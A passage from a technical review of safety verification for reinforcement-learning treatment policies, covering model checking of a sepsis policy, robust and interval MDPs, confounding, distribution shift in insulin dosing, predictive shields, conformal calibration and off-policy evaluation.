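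- It gives no treatment in 32.4% of states, and 21.6% of patients survive without ever receiving any.
- 54% of patients receive the maximum level of fluid without vasopressors at some point.
- 10% receive the maximum level of both at some point.

A clinician can question figures like these, which a survival score alone would not show. Gross suggests using the same method to check how often a policy withholds vasopressors from patients with low blood pressure, one of the hazards in the AI Clinician scenarios.

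Gross removed each of the 47 measurements from the network in turn and recomputed survival. Removing the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours lowered it the most. In a separate test, which shuffled one measurement at a time among the states, the previous fluid dose mattered most in 93.4% of states. Gross concludes that the network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose rather than respond to the condition of the patient's organs, and that it could fail where past doses relate differently to illness.

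Another possible explanation is that the network may use the previous dose just to identify the group. Each state in the benchmark always has the same 47 numbers, the averages for its group, so the network only has to recognise which group it has been given. That would be no better for a real patient, whose measurements match no group's average exactly.

### What "safe" and "exact" mean in this study

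Gross calls the trained policy safe, but the shield's only safety rule was to choose a treatment with the highest survival probability in the model. It set no separate limits on doses or blood pressure. "Safe" therefore meant optimal in the model, and the shield would have allowed a harmful treatment if an error in the table had given it the highest survival probability.

The benchmark's averaging rule makes this worse. In a state where only one treatment passed the threshold of 20, all 25 treatments have identical outcomes in the model. They are therefore all optimal, and the shield allows them all, including doses that clinicians hardly ever gave in that state.

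The matching survival figures also add no evidence that the policy would help patients, since the same table supplied the training, the shield and the test. The network was trained to copy an optimal policy, then trained further under a shield that permitted only optimal treatments. Its survival figure of 0.8751 confirms that the copying worked, which is worth checking because a cloned network can drift.

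The four decimal places reflect the precision of the arithmetic. Gross acknowledges that clustering loses clinical detail and that the transitions reflect treatment between 2001 and 2012, so changes in care may limit their relevance. COOL-MC also handles only policies that depend on the current state and choose from a fixed list of doses. Choudhary and colleagues add that such a policy may change the vasopressor dose abruptly, which can cause high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. The benchmark cannot represent that harm.

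Still, the study is a good argument for using model checking to debug a policy, because the perfect survival score alone would have given no reason to look at the network's inputs.

### Replacing each probability with a range

An interval MDP gives each transition probability a lower and an upper bound instead of a single value. It is the most common kind of robust MDP, a model that allows a whole set of possible transition tables. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describe the calculation as a game. The policy picks a treatment, and an opponent called nature then picks the worst probabilities the set allows. For survival, the value of a state is

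$V(s) = \max_a \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \; \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V(s')$

For a fixed policy, the maximum drops out. The result is a proved lower bound on survival for every table in the set.

Finding the worst probabilities is easy when each treatment in each state has its own independent ranges. Suppose a patient may die (value 0), stay ill (value 0.67) or survive (value 1), with these ranges:

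| Next state | Value | Range | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | 0 | 0.05–0.15 | 0.15 |
| Still ill | 0.67 | 0.50–0.70 | 0.65 |
| Survived | 1 | 0.20–0.40 | 0.20 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.75, which leaves 0.25 of the probability to distribute. The program assigns as much of this as possible to the worst state, which reaches its upper bound after receiving 0.10. The remaining 0.15 goes to the next worst state. The value is then 0.65 × 0.67 + 0.20, or about 0.64. The program repeats this step for every state and treatment until the values converge.

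In the toy model with treatment X, suppose that the 0.7 also comes from data, on 100 patients:

| What the calculation allows for | Survival under X |
|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | 0.86 |
| The 0.8 comes from 50 patients | 0.77–0.92 |
| The 0.7 also comes from 100 patients | 0.74–0.93 |
| The same, with 95% confidence in both ranges together | 0.72–0.94 |

The last row is wider because two separate 95% intervals guarantee only 90% confidence that both are right.

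Ranges can also change which treatment the policy picks. Suppose all five patients who received a rare treatment survived, as did 40 of the 50 who received a common one. An ordinary optimiser chooses the rare treatment because its estimated survival probability is 1.0, compared with 0.8 for the common one. A robust optimiser compares the lower ends of the 95% intervals, which are about 0.57 for the rare treatment and 0.67 for the common one, so it chooses the common one. This handles treatments that look good by chance in the sepsis benchmark more smoothly than a cut-off at 20.

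The drawback is that large models need very wide intervals. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) divides the permitted error equally among all the uncertain transitions. Gross's model has 112,821 transitions. If a developer divides a 5% error among 100,000 of them, the interval for 40 survivors out of 50 widens to about 0.44–0.98, which is valid but nearly useless.

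Lally and colleagues used such models to find the fewest changes to a recorded course of treatment that would have improved its expected outcome under every table in the set. In a simulated sepsis task with 100,000 training courses, the guaranteed values were only slightly below those computed from the true probabilities, but a hospital is unlikely to have that many comparable patients.

An event missing from the records may still be possible. If none of 50 patients died after a treatment, the count ratio gives death a probability of zero, although the 95% interval extends to about 7%. Lally and colleagues assume that the developer already knows which transitions can occur. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends the checking to general temporal-logic requirements and shows that checking becomes harder when a transition's probability range includes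 zero, because the transition may then never occur.

The established model checkers PRISM and Storm both support robust MDPs, so a developer with access to the patient counts could repeat the COOL-MC analysis using ranges for the transition probabilities.

### Robust models for intensive care and cancer

In *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers*, Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2020) studied when to move a deteriorating patient to intensive care before a crisis. They estimated a model with ten levels of severity from 174,632 hospitalisations at 21 Californian hospitals. With so much data, the margins of error on the transition probabilities were only roughly 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points.

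Even errors this small changed mortality in the hospital simulation. Across 20 random tables drawn from within the 95% intervals, the average change was 3.84% relative to the original estimate. A search for harmful tables found increases of 18% to 23% within the narrowest set and 40% to 50% within two others. Random draws make some transitions slightly better and others slightly worse, so the errors largely cancel. A worst-case search pushes every error in the harmful direction, and the effects accumulate as the patient moves from state to state.

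Grand-Clément and colleagues consider the most extreme tables unlikely, because every severity level would have to be worse than estimated at once. They prefer sets in which a few shared factors vary, reasoning that the same physiology affects all levels. Some probabilities in the resulting worst cases fell slightly outside the original intervals. The worst tables also came from a model of a single patient, so the hospital figures are stress tests and not proved bounds.

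The analysis could still change a decision for a hospital that wants to keep average intensive-care occupancy below 72%. The original estimates favour a rule that transfers 27.1% of patients early, but under an unfavourable table that rule leads to 74.0% occupancy. A stricter rule that transfers 10.2% keeps occupancy at 71.9% in the worst case found with the narrowest set.

A newer application is to prostate cancer. Clinicians in a pilot trial paused the drug abiraterone when a blood marker had halved and resumed it when the marker returned to its starting value, so that drug-sensitive cells would survive and hold back resistant ones. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on a tumour model fitted to 32 patients. In simulation, the cancer took an average of 50.4 months to progress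 under an ordinary learned policy, compared with 29.6 under the trial's rule. A robust policy, trained against an opponent that altered the tumour's behaviour, did nearly as well as the ordinary one in the original model and much better when the tumour behaved differently. This is encouraging, because robustness often reduces performance, but the results come only from simulation and are not formal proofs.

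### Unrecorded reasons for treatment

Intervals based on counts account for having too few patients but not for confounding, which occurs when something missing from the records affects both the treatment and the outcome.

Suppose 10,000 patients are in the same recorded state, but clinicians can see at the bedside that half of them are sicker. The drug helps both groups:

| | Sicker patients | Less sick patients |
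|---|---|---|
| Number treated, out of 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Survival with the drug | 60% | 90% |
| Survival without it | 50% | 80% |

Survival would be 75% if everyone got the drug and 65% if no one did. But the records show 66% survival among treated patients and 74% among untreated patients, so the drug appears to reduce survival. The 95% intervals are narrow, 65–67% with the drug and 73–75% without it, but neither contains the true value. Data from more patients would only narrow the intervals around the wrong values. A robust policy based on these intervals would withhold the drug, with a proof that this is the best choice for any survival rates within them.

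*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) derives this bias and widens the ranges to allow for it. The developer chooses Γ, the largest factor by which the hidden information could have changed the odds of treatment. In the example, the odds of treatment are 1 to 1 overall and 4 to 1 for the sicker patients, so Γ is 4. The ranges then become 41–79% survival with the drug and 46–84% without it. Both contain the true values, but they overlap so much that the developer can't tell from the records whether the drug helps. The two ranges first touch when Γ is about 1.3.

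The same robust calculation works with these wider ranges. Γ is hard to choose because a developer can't tell from the records how strongly unrecorded information influenced treatment. The developer can only increase Γ until the conclusion fails, then ask clinicians whether a hidden influence of that size is plausible.

These bounds also assume that the hidden factor is drawn afresh at every step. Bruns-Smith points out that this is usually wrong in medicine, where a factor such as a patient's social circumstances stays the same from visit to visit. The next state then depends on the patient's history as well as the current state, so the recorded states no longer form an MDP. Existing methods for such persistent factors gave bounds too wide to be useful, even with confounding at a single step. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou,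 2023) develops a later method and applies it to MIMIC-III sepsis records, but still assumes that the recorded states behave like an MDP.

Confounding may also help explain why the previous fluid dose was so informative in the sepsis model. A large dose in the records can reflect a clinician's worry about something that none of the 47 measurements captures. Once the policy chooses the doses, the previous dose no longer carries that information, and a network that relies on it is relying on its own earlier output.

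## When the patient differs from the model

A policy that dosed one simulated patient safely, or was proven safe using that patient's equations, may then be used to treat someone who clears insulin faster, catches flu or skips lunch. Researchers call any difference between the patients or conditions used to develop or verify a policy and those in actual use *distribution shift*. The term covers several problems, and proofs handle some much better than others.

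### Kinds of variation

In *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation*, Deng, Arao and colleagues (2026) fitted equations for glucose, insulin and exercise to the sensor, pump, meal and heart-rate records of six people with type 1 diabetes. Two of the six had similar insulin doses and meals, yet one cleared insulin from the blood almost twice as fast as the other.

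The same patient also changes over time. Illness, hormones and exercise alter the response to insulin. Deng and colleagues got a better fit when they let their model's parameters vary over the month. In one person, the estimated rate at which exercise depletes insulin rose suddenly just after exercise had caused low blood sugar.

Some events, such as a snack, a manual injection or a missed dose, never reach the record. If a pump's tube is blocked, the record may show 4 units of active insulin that the patient never received, and a policy that relies on the record will hold back insulin while glucose climbs.

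Finally, the equations can have the wrong form. Deng and colleagues left out the delay before insulin acts and the depletion of the liver's glucose stores during long exercise. Adjusting the parameters can't make up for these missing effects, just as no single elimination rate could reproduce vancomycin's fast and slow decline.

| Variation | Does a proof over parameter ranges cover it? |
|---|---|
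| Between patients | Yes, for patients whose values lie within the ranges |
| Within one patient over time | Only if the proof lets the values change from step to step |
| Unrecorded events | Only if the model includes them as a separate, bounded disturbance |
| Wrong form of model | No, unless the developer adds an error term large enough to contain the difference |

The condition about changing values is easy to overlook. Suppose each unit of insulin lowers glucose by s mg/dL, with s between 40 and 60, and half the active insulin acts in each step. A policy has learned s correctly from the patient's recent readings. To keep glucose G at 70 or above, it gives (G − 70)/s units. At a glucose of 150, that is 2 units if s is 40 and 1.33 units if s is 60. Glucose settles at 70 in both cases, so a proof could cover every fixed s in the range.

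Suppose the patient with s = 40 takes the 2 units and goes for a run. The first unit lowers glucose to 110. The run raises s to 60, and the second unit lowers glucose to 50. s stayed within the range, but it changed after the dose. To cover the run, the policy has to assume 60 all the time, which means giving this patient a third less insulin on ordinary days.

The kind of variation isn't always clear from the records. If a fitted parameter can change from hour to hour, it can also compensate for an unrecorded snack or a delay missing from the model. Parameter ranges taken from such a fit may therefore reflect faults in the model as well as differences in physiology.

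One response is to build a separate model and policy for each person, as Deng and colleagues did. Both of their training algorithms increased the time that each of the six people spent between 80 and 180 mg/dL. But they evaluated each policy on the equations they had fitted to that person, using the same recorded meals and exercise as in training, and they kept the best training episode. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the policies would perform over the following month, and even weaker evidence that they would prevent hypoglycaemia, which occurred mainly in one of the six.

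### Eight algorithms on unseen patients

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng measured the effect of differences between patients. They built a simulator from the UVA/Padova equations, with versions for type 1 diabetes, type 2 diabetes with a pump and type 2 diabetes without one. Each version has ten virtual children, ten adolescents and ten adults. The policy recommends insulin doses and meals, while background insulin follows a fixed schedule.

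For each type of diabetes and age group, the researchers trained a policy on patient 1 only. Training lasted 5 million five-minute steps, or about 48 years of simulated treatment. They then ran the policy for seven simulated days on each of the other nine patients, without further training. They repeated this with eight constrained algorithms, including CPO and several Lagrangian methods. The table gives time in range in per cent. Its last three columns give the percentage points that a shield added on the unseen patients.

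| Algorithm | Training patient | Unseen patients | Shield, type 1 | Shield, type 2 with pump | Shield, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3 | 75.2 | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
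| TRPO-Lag | 82.8 | 74.4 | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

Seven algorithms lost between 8.4 and 12.7 points. Kwon and colleagues count a policy as safe if time in range is above 80% and a risk index, which weights lows more heavily than highs, is below 5. All seven algorithms met both criteria on the training patient but failed both on the unseen patients.

PCPO, the projection method that had done well on simulated robots, reached only 36.7% on the patient it was trained on. It never learned the task, so its small improvement on other patients is not evidence of robustness.

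The theorems about these algorithms hold for one set of transition probabilities, and a different patient has different ones, so the drop doesn't contradict them.

### How much of the gap comes from training on one patient

Training on a single patient probably accounts for most of the loss, though the study can't confirm this. Kwon and colleagues used one training patient to imitate a shortage of data, and argue that this forces the policy to learn general dynamics. It seems more likely that the policy learns only that patient's dynamics, since it has no reason to allow for other patients, however long it trains. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which draws a different virtual patient for each training episode. The study did not compare policies trained this way, so it can't show how much of the loss would remain.

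Patient number 1 may also be easier to treat than the average of the other nine. A developer could check by training a separate policy on each of the nine and testing it on that patient. The insulin controller of Zhao, Chaw and colleagues, which used a separate policy for each virtual patient, kept the median patient in range 87% of the time. Their simulator had different settings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of these patients are not especially hard to control.

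If single-patient training is the main cause, the gap is avoidable in simulation. It would still be a reason for caution about studies that train and test on the same virtual patient, since their results are comparable to the "training patient" column above. All 30 virtual patients also share the same equations, so the experiment does not account for errors in the form of the model.

### A glucose predictor that adapts to the patient

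Kwon and colleagues tried to close the gap with a shield instead of more varied training. The shield uses a learned glucose predictor that adjusts to a new patient in four steps:

1. A neural network condenses the recent history of glucose, active insulin, food and doses into a hidden state.
2. Several smaller networks, each acting as a differential equation, carry this state forward. Each produces a candidate curve of glucose changes over the next two hours.
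3. The program takes earlier stretches of the patient's own record and finds the mixture of curves that fits them best.
4. It adds the mixed curve to the current glucose reading.

The third step is ordinary least squares with a small penalty on large weights:

$w^* = \arg\min_w \|Gw - y\|^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2$

Here y contains the observed glucose changes, and G contains the candidate curves for the same periods. Only the weights w differ from patient to patient, so the networks need no retraining. Until the predictor has enough history, the shield uses only fixed rules.

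At each decision, the shield pairs the insulin doses that the policy favours most with every possible meal size. It flags a combination if predicted glucose falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold somewhat below 180.

Averaged over the eight algorithms, the shield added 4.5 percentage points of time in range in type 1 diabetes, 7.8 in type 2 with a pump and 4.4 in type 2 without one. For type 1, the paper gives an average of 6.08, which is close to the average without CUP and PCPO, which both got slightly worse. The shield can only reweight what the policy proposes, so it could not make PCPO perform well.

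Without a pump, glucose became more variable under three algorithms, with the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) rising by 4.4 to 5.5 points. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to rescue meals that quickly raise dangerously low glucose, and call it effective emergency treatment. That is plausible, because low-glucose events became rarer. But high-glucose events became more common under the same three algorithms, so some rescue meals probably raised glucose too far.

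Some averages also come from very uneven results. For CPO without a pump, the shielded rate of low-glucose events is 9.69%, with a standard deviation of 16.59. Three numbers can only have that spread if one is about 29 and the other two are near zero. The largest gain without a pump, CRPO's 11.8 points, has a reported spread of zero, which suggests a single run.

The choice of shield also depends on which harm matters most. These are the results for CPO in type 1 diabetes, where the event columns give frequencies of events and not shares of time:

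| | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% | 27.6% |
| Rule-based shield | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 36.4% |
| Predictive shield | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 24.2% |

In type 1 diabetes, the rule-based shield left fewer low-glucose events than the predictive shield for all eight algorithms. The paper's explanation for the rule-based shield's poor results, overshooting insulin doses, therefore can't be complete. Although the study ranks it lower, the rule-based shield may be the better starting point for a developer who treats hypoglycaemia as a hard constraint and tolerates some high glucose.

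The predictive shield may also have had an advantage over the policies it corrected. Its predictor learned from 15 days of simulated data per age group, and the researchers tested its accuracy on five other days. The paper does not make clear whether the two sets contain different patients. If the predictor's training data included the nine test patients, part of the shield's benefit came from data that the policies never had.

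In a further test, the virtual patients accepted only 75% or 50% of the recommendations. Shielded PPO-Lag's time in range fell from 84.4% to 81.9% and 80.7%, still about five points higher than without the shield. CRPO's fell further, from 86.2% to 76.5%. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried four shield strengths in each condition and reported the one with the highest time in range.

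The test did not include unannounced meals. Both the policy and the predictor receive the time and size of the next scheduled meal. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that an unannounced meal or acute stress may invalidate the forecast.

### The shield's theorem

The study also proves a safety theorem for its shield. Let Ĝ be predicted glucose and G actual glucose over the next two hours. The theorem assumes that the predictor rarely overestimates by more than ε:

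$P\left(\max_\tau\,(\hat{G}_\tau - G_\tau) \le \varepsilon\right) \ge 1-\alpha$

If the shield permits a dose only when predicted glucose stays at 70 + ε or above, actual glucose stays at 70 or above with probability at least 1 − α. This is because whenever the overestimate is at most ε, actual glucose is at least the prediction minus ε, which is at least 70.

The result therefore depends entirely on ε and α. Kwon and colleagues set ε to 10 mg/dL, roughly twice the predictor's root-mean-square error of 4.42 mg/dL, but they never measure α. If the errors followed a normal distribution centred on zero, the predictor would have about a 1.2% chance of overestimating by more than 10 mg/dL at any one moment.

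The paper's appendix gives much larger errors for an unseen test set. With weights fitted to each patient, the average error ranged from 8.1 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30.0 mg/dL for children with type 1. The average error exceeded the 10 mg/dL margin in five of the nine combinations of diabetes type and age. Under the same normal assumption, the predictor would overestimate by more than 10 mg/dL about 16% of the time in the best group and 39% in the worst. The largest overestimate in a two-hour window would exceed 10 mg/dL even more often.

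An α measured as an average would not be enough either. Suppose the predictor overestimates by more than ε in 10 of 1,000 decisions, so that α is 1%. The shield permits a risky dose in 50 of the 1,000, and all ten errors are among those 50. One in five of the risky doses it permits is then unsafe. Errors could realistically cluster this way, because overestimating future glucose can lead the shield to permit a risky dose. For the theorem to apply to each permitted dose, the bound has to hold in every state, not just on average.

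The shield in the experiments also differs from the one in the theorem, which forbids flagged doses. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of a flagged dose's probability and then rescales all the probabilities. If the policy gives a flagged dose a probability of 90% and a safe one 10%, subtracting 5 still leaves the flagged dose with 5.7%, and subtracting 10 leaves 0.04%. The researchers chose the penalty for each algorithm based on performance on validation data.

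The shield checks only the doses that the policy ranks highest. It also pauses the predictive check when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors in that range made it repeatedly recommend rescue food. The theorem's rule would be unusable there anyway, because its two-hour window starts with the current reading, and a reading below 80 would rule out every action. Below 70, the simulator rejects insulin doses. A real pump would need the same rule built in, because otherwise the policy would act unshielded while the check is paused.

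Even if the theorem applied with α = 0.01, it would cover only two hours. A day has 12 such windows and a week has 84. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one is

$1 - 0.99^{12} \approx 11\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.99^{84} \approx 57\%$

for a day and a week. To keep the weekly chance at 1%, α would have to be about 0.00012. Failures in real patients are unlikely to be independent. They would tend to cluster in people whom the predictor fits badly, which lowers the share of patients harmed in a week but exposes some of them repeatedly.

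### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a way to choose ε from data without assuming that errors follow a normal distribution, or that the predictor is any good. For the glucose shield it would work like this:

1. Train the predictor and then leave it unchanged.
2. Collect records from n patients who played no part in the training.
3. For each of them, compute a score, here the largest overestimate of glucose in one randomly chosen two-hour window.
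4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This score is ε.

With 99 patients and α = 0.05, k is 95, so ε is the 95th smallest score. If the new patient is like the others, their score is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the first 95, and so no larger than ε.

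A strict guarantee requires many patients. With 99 patients, α = 0.01 requires setting ε to the largest score, and with fewer no finite ε is valid. The nine unseen patients in an age group of the diabetes study could support 90% at best. An α of 0.00012 would take about 8,400 patients. More windows from the same patients don't help, because 1,000 windows from ten patients still cover only ten people. It is better to score each patient by the largest overestimate in their whole week. This widens the margin, but α then applies to the week, so there is no need to multiply the risk of one window by 84.

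Here, "like the others" means that the patients must be *exchangeable*, so that shuffling the calibration patients and the new one would not change the probabilities. Trial volunteers and the general public are usually not exchangeable. Changing the controller can also break the assumption. If developers collect the scores under one policy and then install another, the new doses take patients into states where the predictor may be less accurate. Even changing ε alters which doses the shield permits, so developers should test the final combination again on new patients.

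The guarantee is also an average over patients. Suppose 900 adults and 100 children use the system, and the margin fails for 2% of the adults and 32% of the children. The total is 18 + 32 = 50 failures in 1,000 patients, which meets the promised 5%. The diabetes predictor could easily produce this pattern, since its average error in type 1 diabetes was 12.8 mg/dL for adults and 30.0 mg/dL for children. Calibrating each group separately fixes the problem only for the groups a developer thinks of, and each group then needs its own 99 patients to reach a 1% failure rate.

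The margin's true failure rate also depends on which patients happen to be in the calibration set. With 99 patients and α = 0.05, it will usually lie between 2% and 10%.

### Conformal policy learning

Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, apply the same ranking idea to the decision to treat. Their method covers a single yes-or-no treatment with a good or bad outcome. A patient is harmed if the outcome is bad with the treatment and would have been good without it. The method limits the probability that a new patient receives the treatment and is harmed by it:

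$P(\text{treated and harmed}) \le \alpha$

Nobody can observe this harm directly, because each patient either gets the treatment or does not. Jin and Egami therefore count everyone who might have been harmed, meaning treated people who had a bad outcome and untreated people who had a good outcome but might have done worse with the treatment.

A separate set of data trains a score that ranks people by expected benefit relative to possible harm. For a new person, the method counts the possibly harmed people in the calibration data who rank at least as favourably and computes

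$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of such people}}{1 + n}$

The method treats the new patient only if p is at most α. With 199 calibration patients and α = 0.05, this means the count used to compute p must be nine or lower. For each type of patient, the method uses either treated or untreated people, whichever gives the tighter bound on harm, to avoid counting too many people as possibly harmed.

For a randomised trial with known assignment probabilities, the guarantee holds at any sample size, even if the score is poor, although fewer people then benefit. For ordinary patient records, the guarantee is approximate and improves as the data grow. It also needs an accurate model of either how clinicians chose treatments or the outcomes, and it assumes that the records contain every factor that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

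In simulations, the new method kept harm at or below a 10% limit, while three alternatives far exceeded it. The simulations made the hidden link between the two outcomes as unfavourable as possible, and one of the alternatives explicitly assumes this does not happen. The new method could also exceed its limit, though only moderately, when both models for observational data were wrong.

The real application used an earlier, non-medical experiment in which an AI chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. Treating all 667 people in the test set had an estimated harm rate of 3.9%. With a limit of 2.5%, the method chose 605 of them for treatment, with an estimated harm rate of 2.5% and a standard error of 0.9 points. This kept most of the benefit, as the share of people with weak belief afterwards was 25.4%, compared with 27.4% if everyone had the conversation and 10.0% if nobody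 did.

As in the two-treatment example, the limit applies to *all* patients together, not to the treated patients alone. Jin and Egami point out that treating a random 2.5% of people satisfies a 2.5% limit even if the treatment harms every one of them. The method also does not extend directly to insulin, where patients take a series of doses and "no treatment" is not a safe alternative.

Reweighting the calibration data can correct for some distribution shift. If older patients make up 20% of the calibration data but 40% of a new hospital's patients, each older patient counts double and each younger one counts three-quarters. This works when the two patient populations differ only in recorded characteristics, but it can't correct for differences in how patients with the same recorded characteristics respond to treatment.

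### Adapting to a new patient without unsafe trials

A policy can also start cautiously and learn about the patient as it goes. Meta-learning prepares a policy for this by training it on many related tasks, so that it needs less experience to learn a new one. In medicine, each task would be a patient. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) adds a constraint that has to hold while the policy adapts.

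During training in a simulator, the algorithm collects a set of representative tasks and finds a good policy for each. It also finds one cautious policy that meets the constraint on all of them with some margin. For a new task, it picks the most promising of the specialised policies as a candidate. It runs the cautious policy most of the time and the candidate occasionally, then compares the rewards and costs with those predicted from training. If they match, it uses the candidate more and more often; otherwise, it discards the candidate and tries another.

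Under the theorem, with high probability, every mixture the algorithm tries meets the constraint and the final one is close to optimal. This result depends mainly on the assumptions that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks and that some single policy is safe on every task. For insulin, a policy that is safe for all patients may not exist, because very low doses would protect everyone from hypoglycaemia but could leave some people at risk of ketoacidosis.

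The constraint also applies to an expected total, averaged over the cautious policy and the candidate. Take a scale on which 0 is the limit, −10 is the worst possible result and the cautious policy scores +1. If the small allowance for training error is ignored, the algorithm's formula starts the candidate at one run in 21. Even if the candidate scores −10, the average is

$\frac{20 \times 1 + 1 \times (-10)}{21} \approx 0.48$

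which meets the constraint. For a patient whose runs each last a day, this would permit one day in 21 with the worst outcome on the scale. A treatment policy would need a shield for the candidate's days, or a limit on every run instead of on the average.

Ni and Kamgarpour tested the algorithm on a 7 × 7 grid, where an agent has to reach a goal while limiting its time in unsafe squares. The tasks differed only in the chance that a move goes astray. On ten new tasks, the algorithm never broke the constraint and lost about half as much reward while learning as the best of three other methods. Differences between these tasks are far easier to handle than differences between patients. The most cautious policy was easy to find, because any policy that is safe when moves go astray most often is also safe when they go astray less often.

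The amount of experience required may be the biggest obstacle. In the theorem, it grows with $(1-\gamma)^{-5}$, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9 that factor alone is 100,000, and Ni and Kamgarpour prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the hardest cases. Real patients may be much easier than the hardest cases. But their bodies change while the policy is learning, and the theorem assumes that the task stays the same.

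## Patient records, trials and the safety case

The proofs described so far depend on facts that no verifier can check, such as how far a unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose, how wrong a sensor can be, and how often a predictor's error exceeds its margin. Evidence for these facts must come from patients. Developers usually begin with old records, since analysing them harms nobody, and run trials for questions they can't answer from the records.

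### Estimating a policy's results from old records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how patients would fare under a new policy, using records of patients treated under another one. The obvious approach is to find the patients whose clinicians happened to do what the new policy would have done, and count how many survived. These patients are rarely a fair sample, because clinicians choose that treatment more often for some kinds of patient than for others. Importance weighting corrects for this by giving each record the weight

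$w = \prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}$

Here π is the probability that the new policy gives the recorded treatment, and b is the probability that clinicians gave it. The estimate is the average over all records of the weight times the outcome.

Take the 10,000 patients from the confounding example and a policy that gives everyone the drug. Clinicians gave it to one in five of the less sick patients, so each treated patient in that group counts five times. They gave it to four in five of the sicker patients, so each of those counts 1.25 times. Among the treated, 900 less sick and 2,400 sicker patients survived, which gives

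$\frac{900 \times 5 + 2400 \times 1.25}{10{,}000} = 75\%$

This is the right answer, whereas the plain average among treated patients was 66%. But calculating the weights requires records of who was sicker. Without them, every treated patient gets the same weight and the estimate is 66% again.

The method also requires that clinicians gave the policy's treatment at least occasionally in every state where the policy would use it. The records must accurately show what patients received. Zhao points out that a recorded "action" may be only an order, and the drug may not have been given.

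Long treatments also leave few records that can be used to evaluate a policy. Suppose a policy always picks one treatment in each state, and clinicians picked the same one half the time at each of ten steps. A record gets a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, if it follows the policy throughout, and zero if it departs even once. Out of 17,000 records, roughly the size of the sepsis benchmark, only about 17 follow the policy throughout, and the estimate depends entirely on them. If 14 of those 17 patients survived, the 95% interval for survival runs from 57% to 96%. The clinicians' patients survived about 77% of the time, so the policy could be much worse than the clinicians or much better.

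The estimate can even exceed 100%. If 21 records happen to follow the policy and 17 of those patients survive, the formula gives 17 × 1,024 ÷ 17,000, or 102% survival. Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of records gives 81%, but this introduces a small bias and the estimate still relies on only 21 patients.

Errors in b also multiply over the steps. If the developer estimates that clinicians chose the policy's treatment 40% of the time for one group of patients, but the true figure is 50%, that group gets about nine times the weight it should after ten steps.

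Patient records are much more informative about a policy that differs little from the recorded treatment. If the two agree 90% of the time at each step, about 5,900 of the 17,000 records match the policy at all ten steps. But an insulin pump makes 288 decisions a day, and even with 99% agreement at each one, only about 6% of days would match the policy throughout.

A second approach trains a model to predict outcomes and asks it what would happen under the new policy. Its estimates vary less, but they are wrong wherever the model is wrong. Doubly robust estimators combine the two. For a single decision, the estimate is

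$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left[\hat Q(s_i,\pi) + w_i\left(R_i - \hat Q(s_i,a_i)\right)\right]$

where R is the recorded outcome and Q̂ is the model's prediction, first for the policy's treatment and then for the one the patient received. The second term uses the weighted records to correct the model's errors. On average the result is right in large samples if either the weights or the predictions are. Every one of these methods still assumes that the records contain the reasons for treatment, so, as Zhao argues, agreement between them is a useful check but no excuse for ignoring what they share.

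Zhao wants studies to report several estimators, intervals, simple clinical baselines and the effective sample size,

$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$

which is 17 in the ten-step example, despite the 17,000 records. A reader who sees only the larger number will badly overrate the evidence.

Many published estimates may be unreliable. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, warn that earlier work lacked a standard procedure and often used strategies that can produce overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations. Testing a policy on a second database helps somewhat, because it can reveal that the policy learned one hospital's practices. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*,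 trained a steroid policy on one intensive-care database and checked it on another. But clinicians, not the policy, chose the treatments in both databases.

### Demanding a bound on harm

An estimate of 75% survival is not yet a safety guarantee, because the truth may be lower. In *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (2019), Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed Seldonian algorithms, which return a new policy only if the data support its safety with a chosen confidence. The requirement is

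$P\left(g(a(D)) \le 0\right) \ge 1-\delta$

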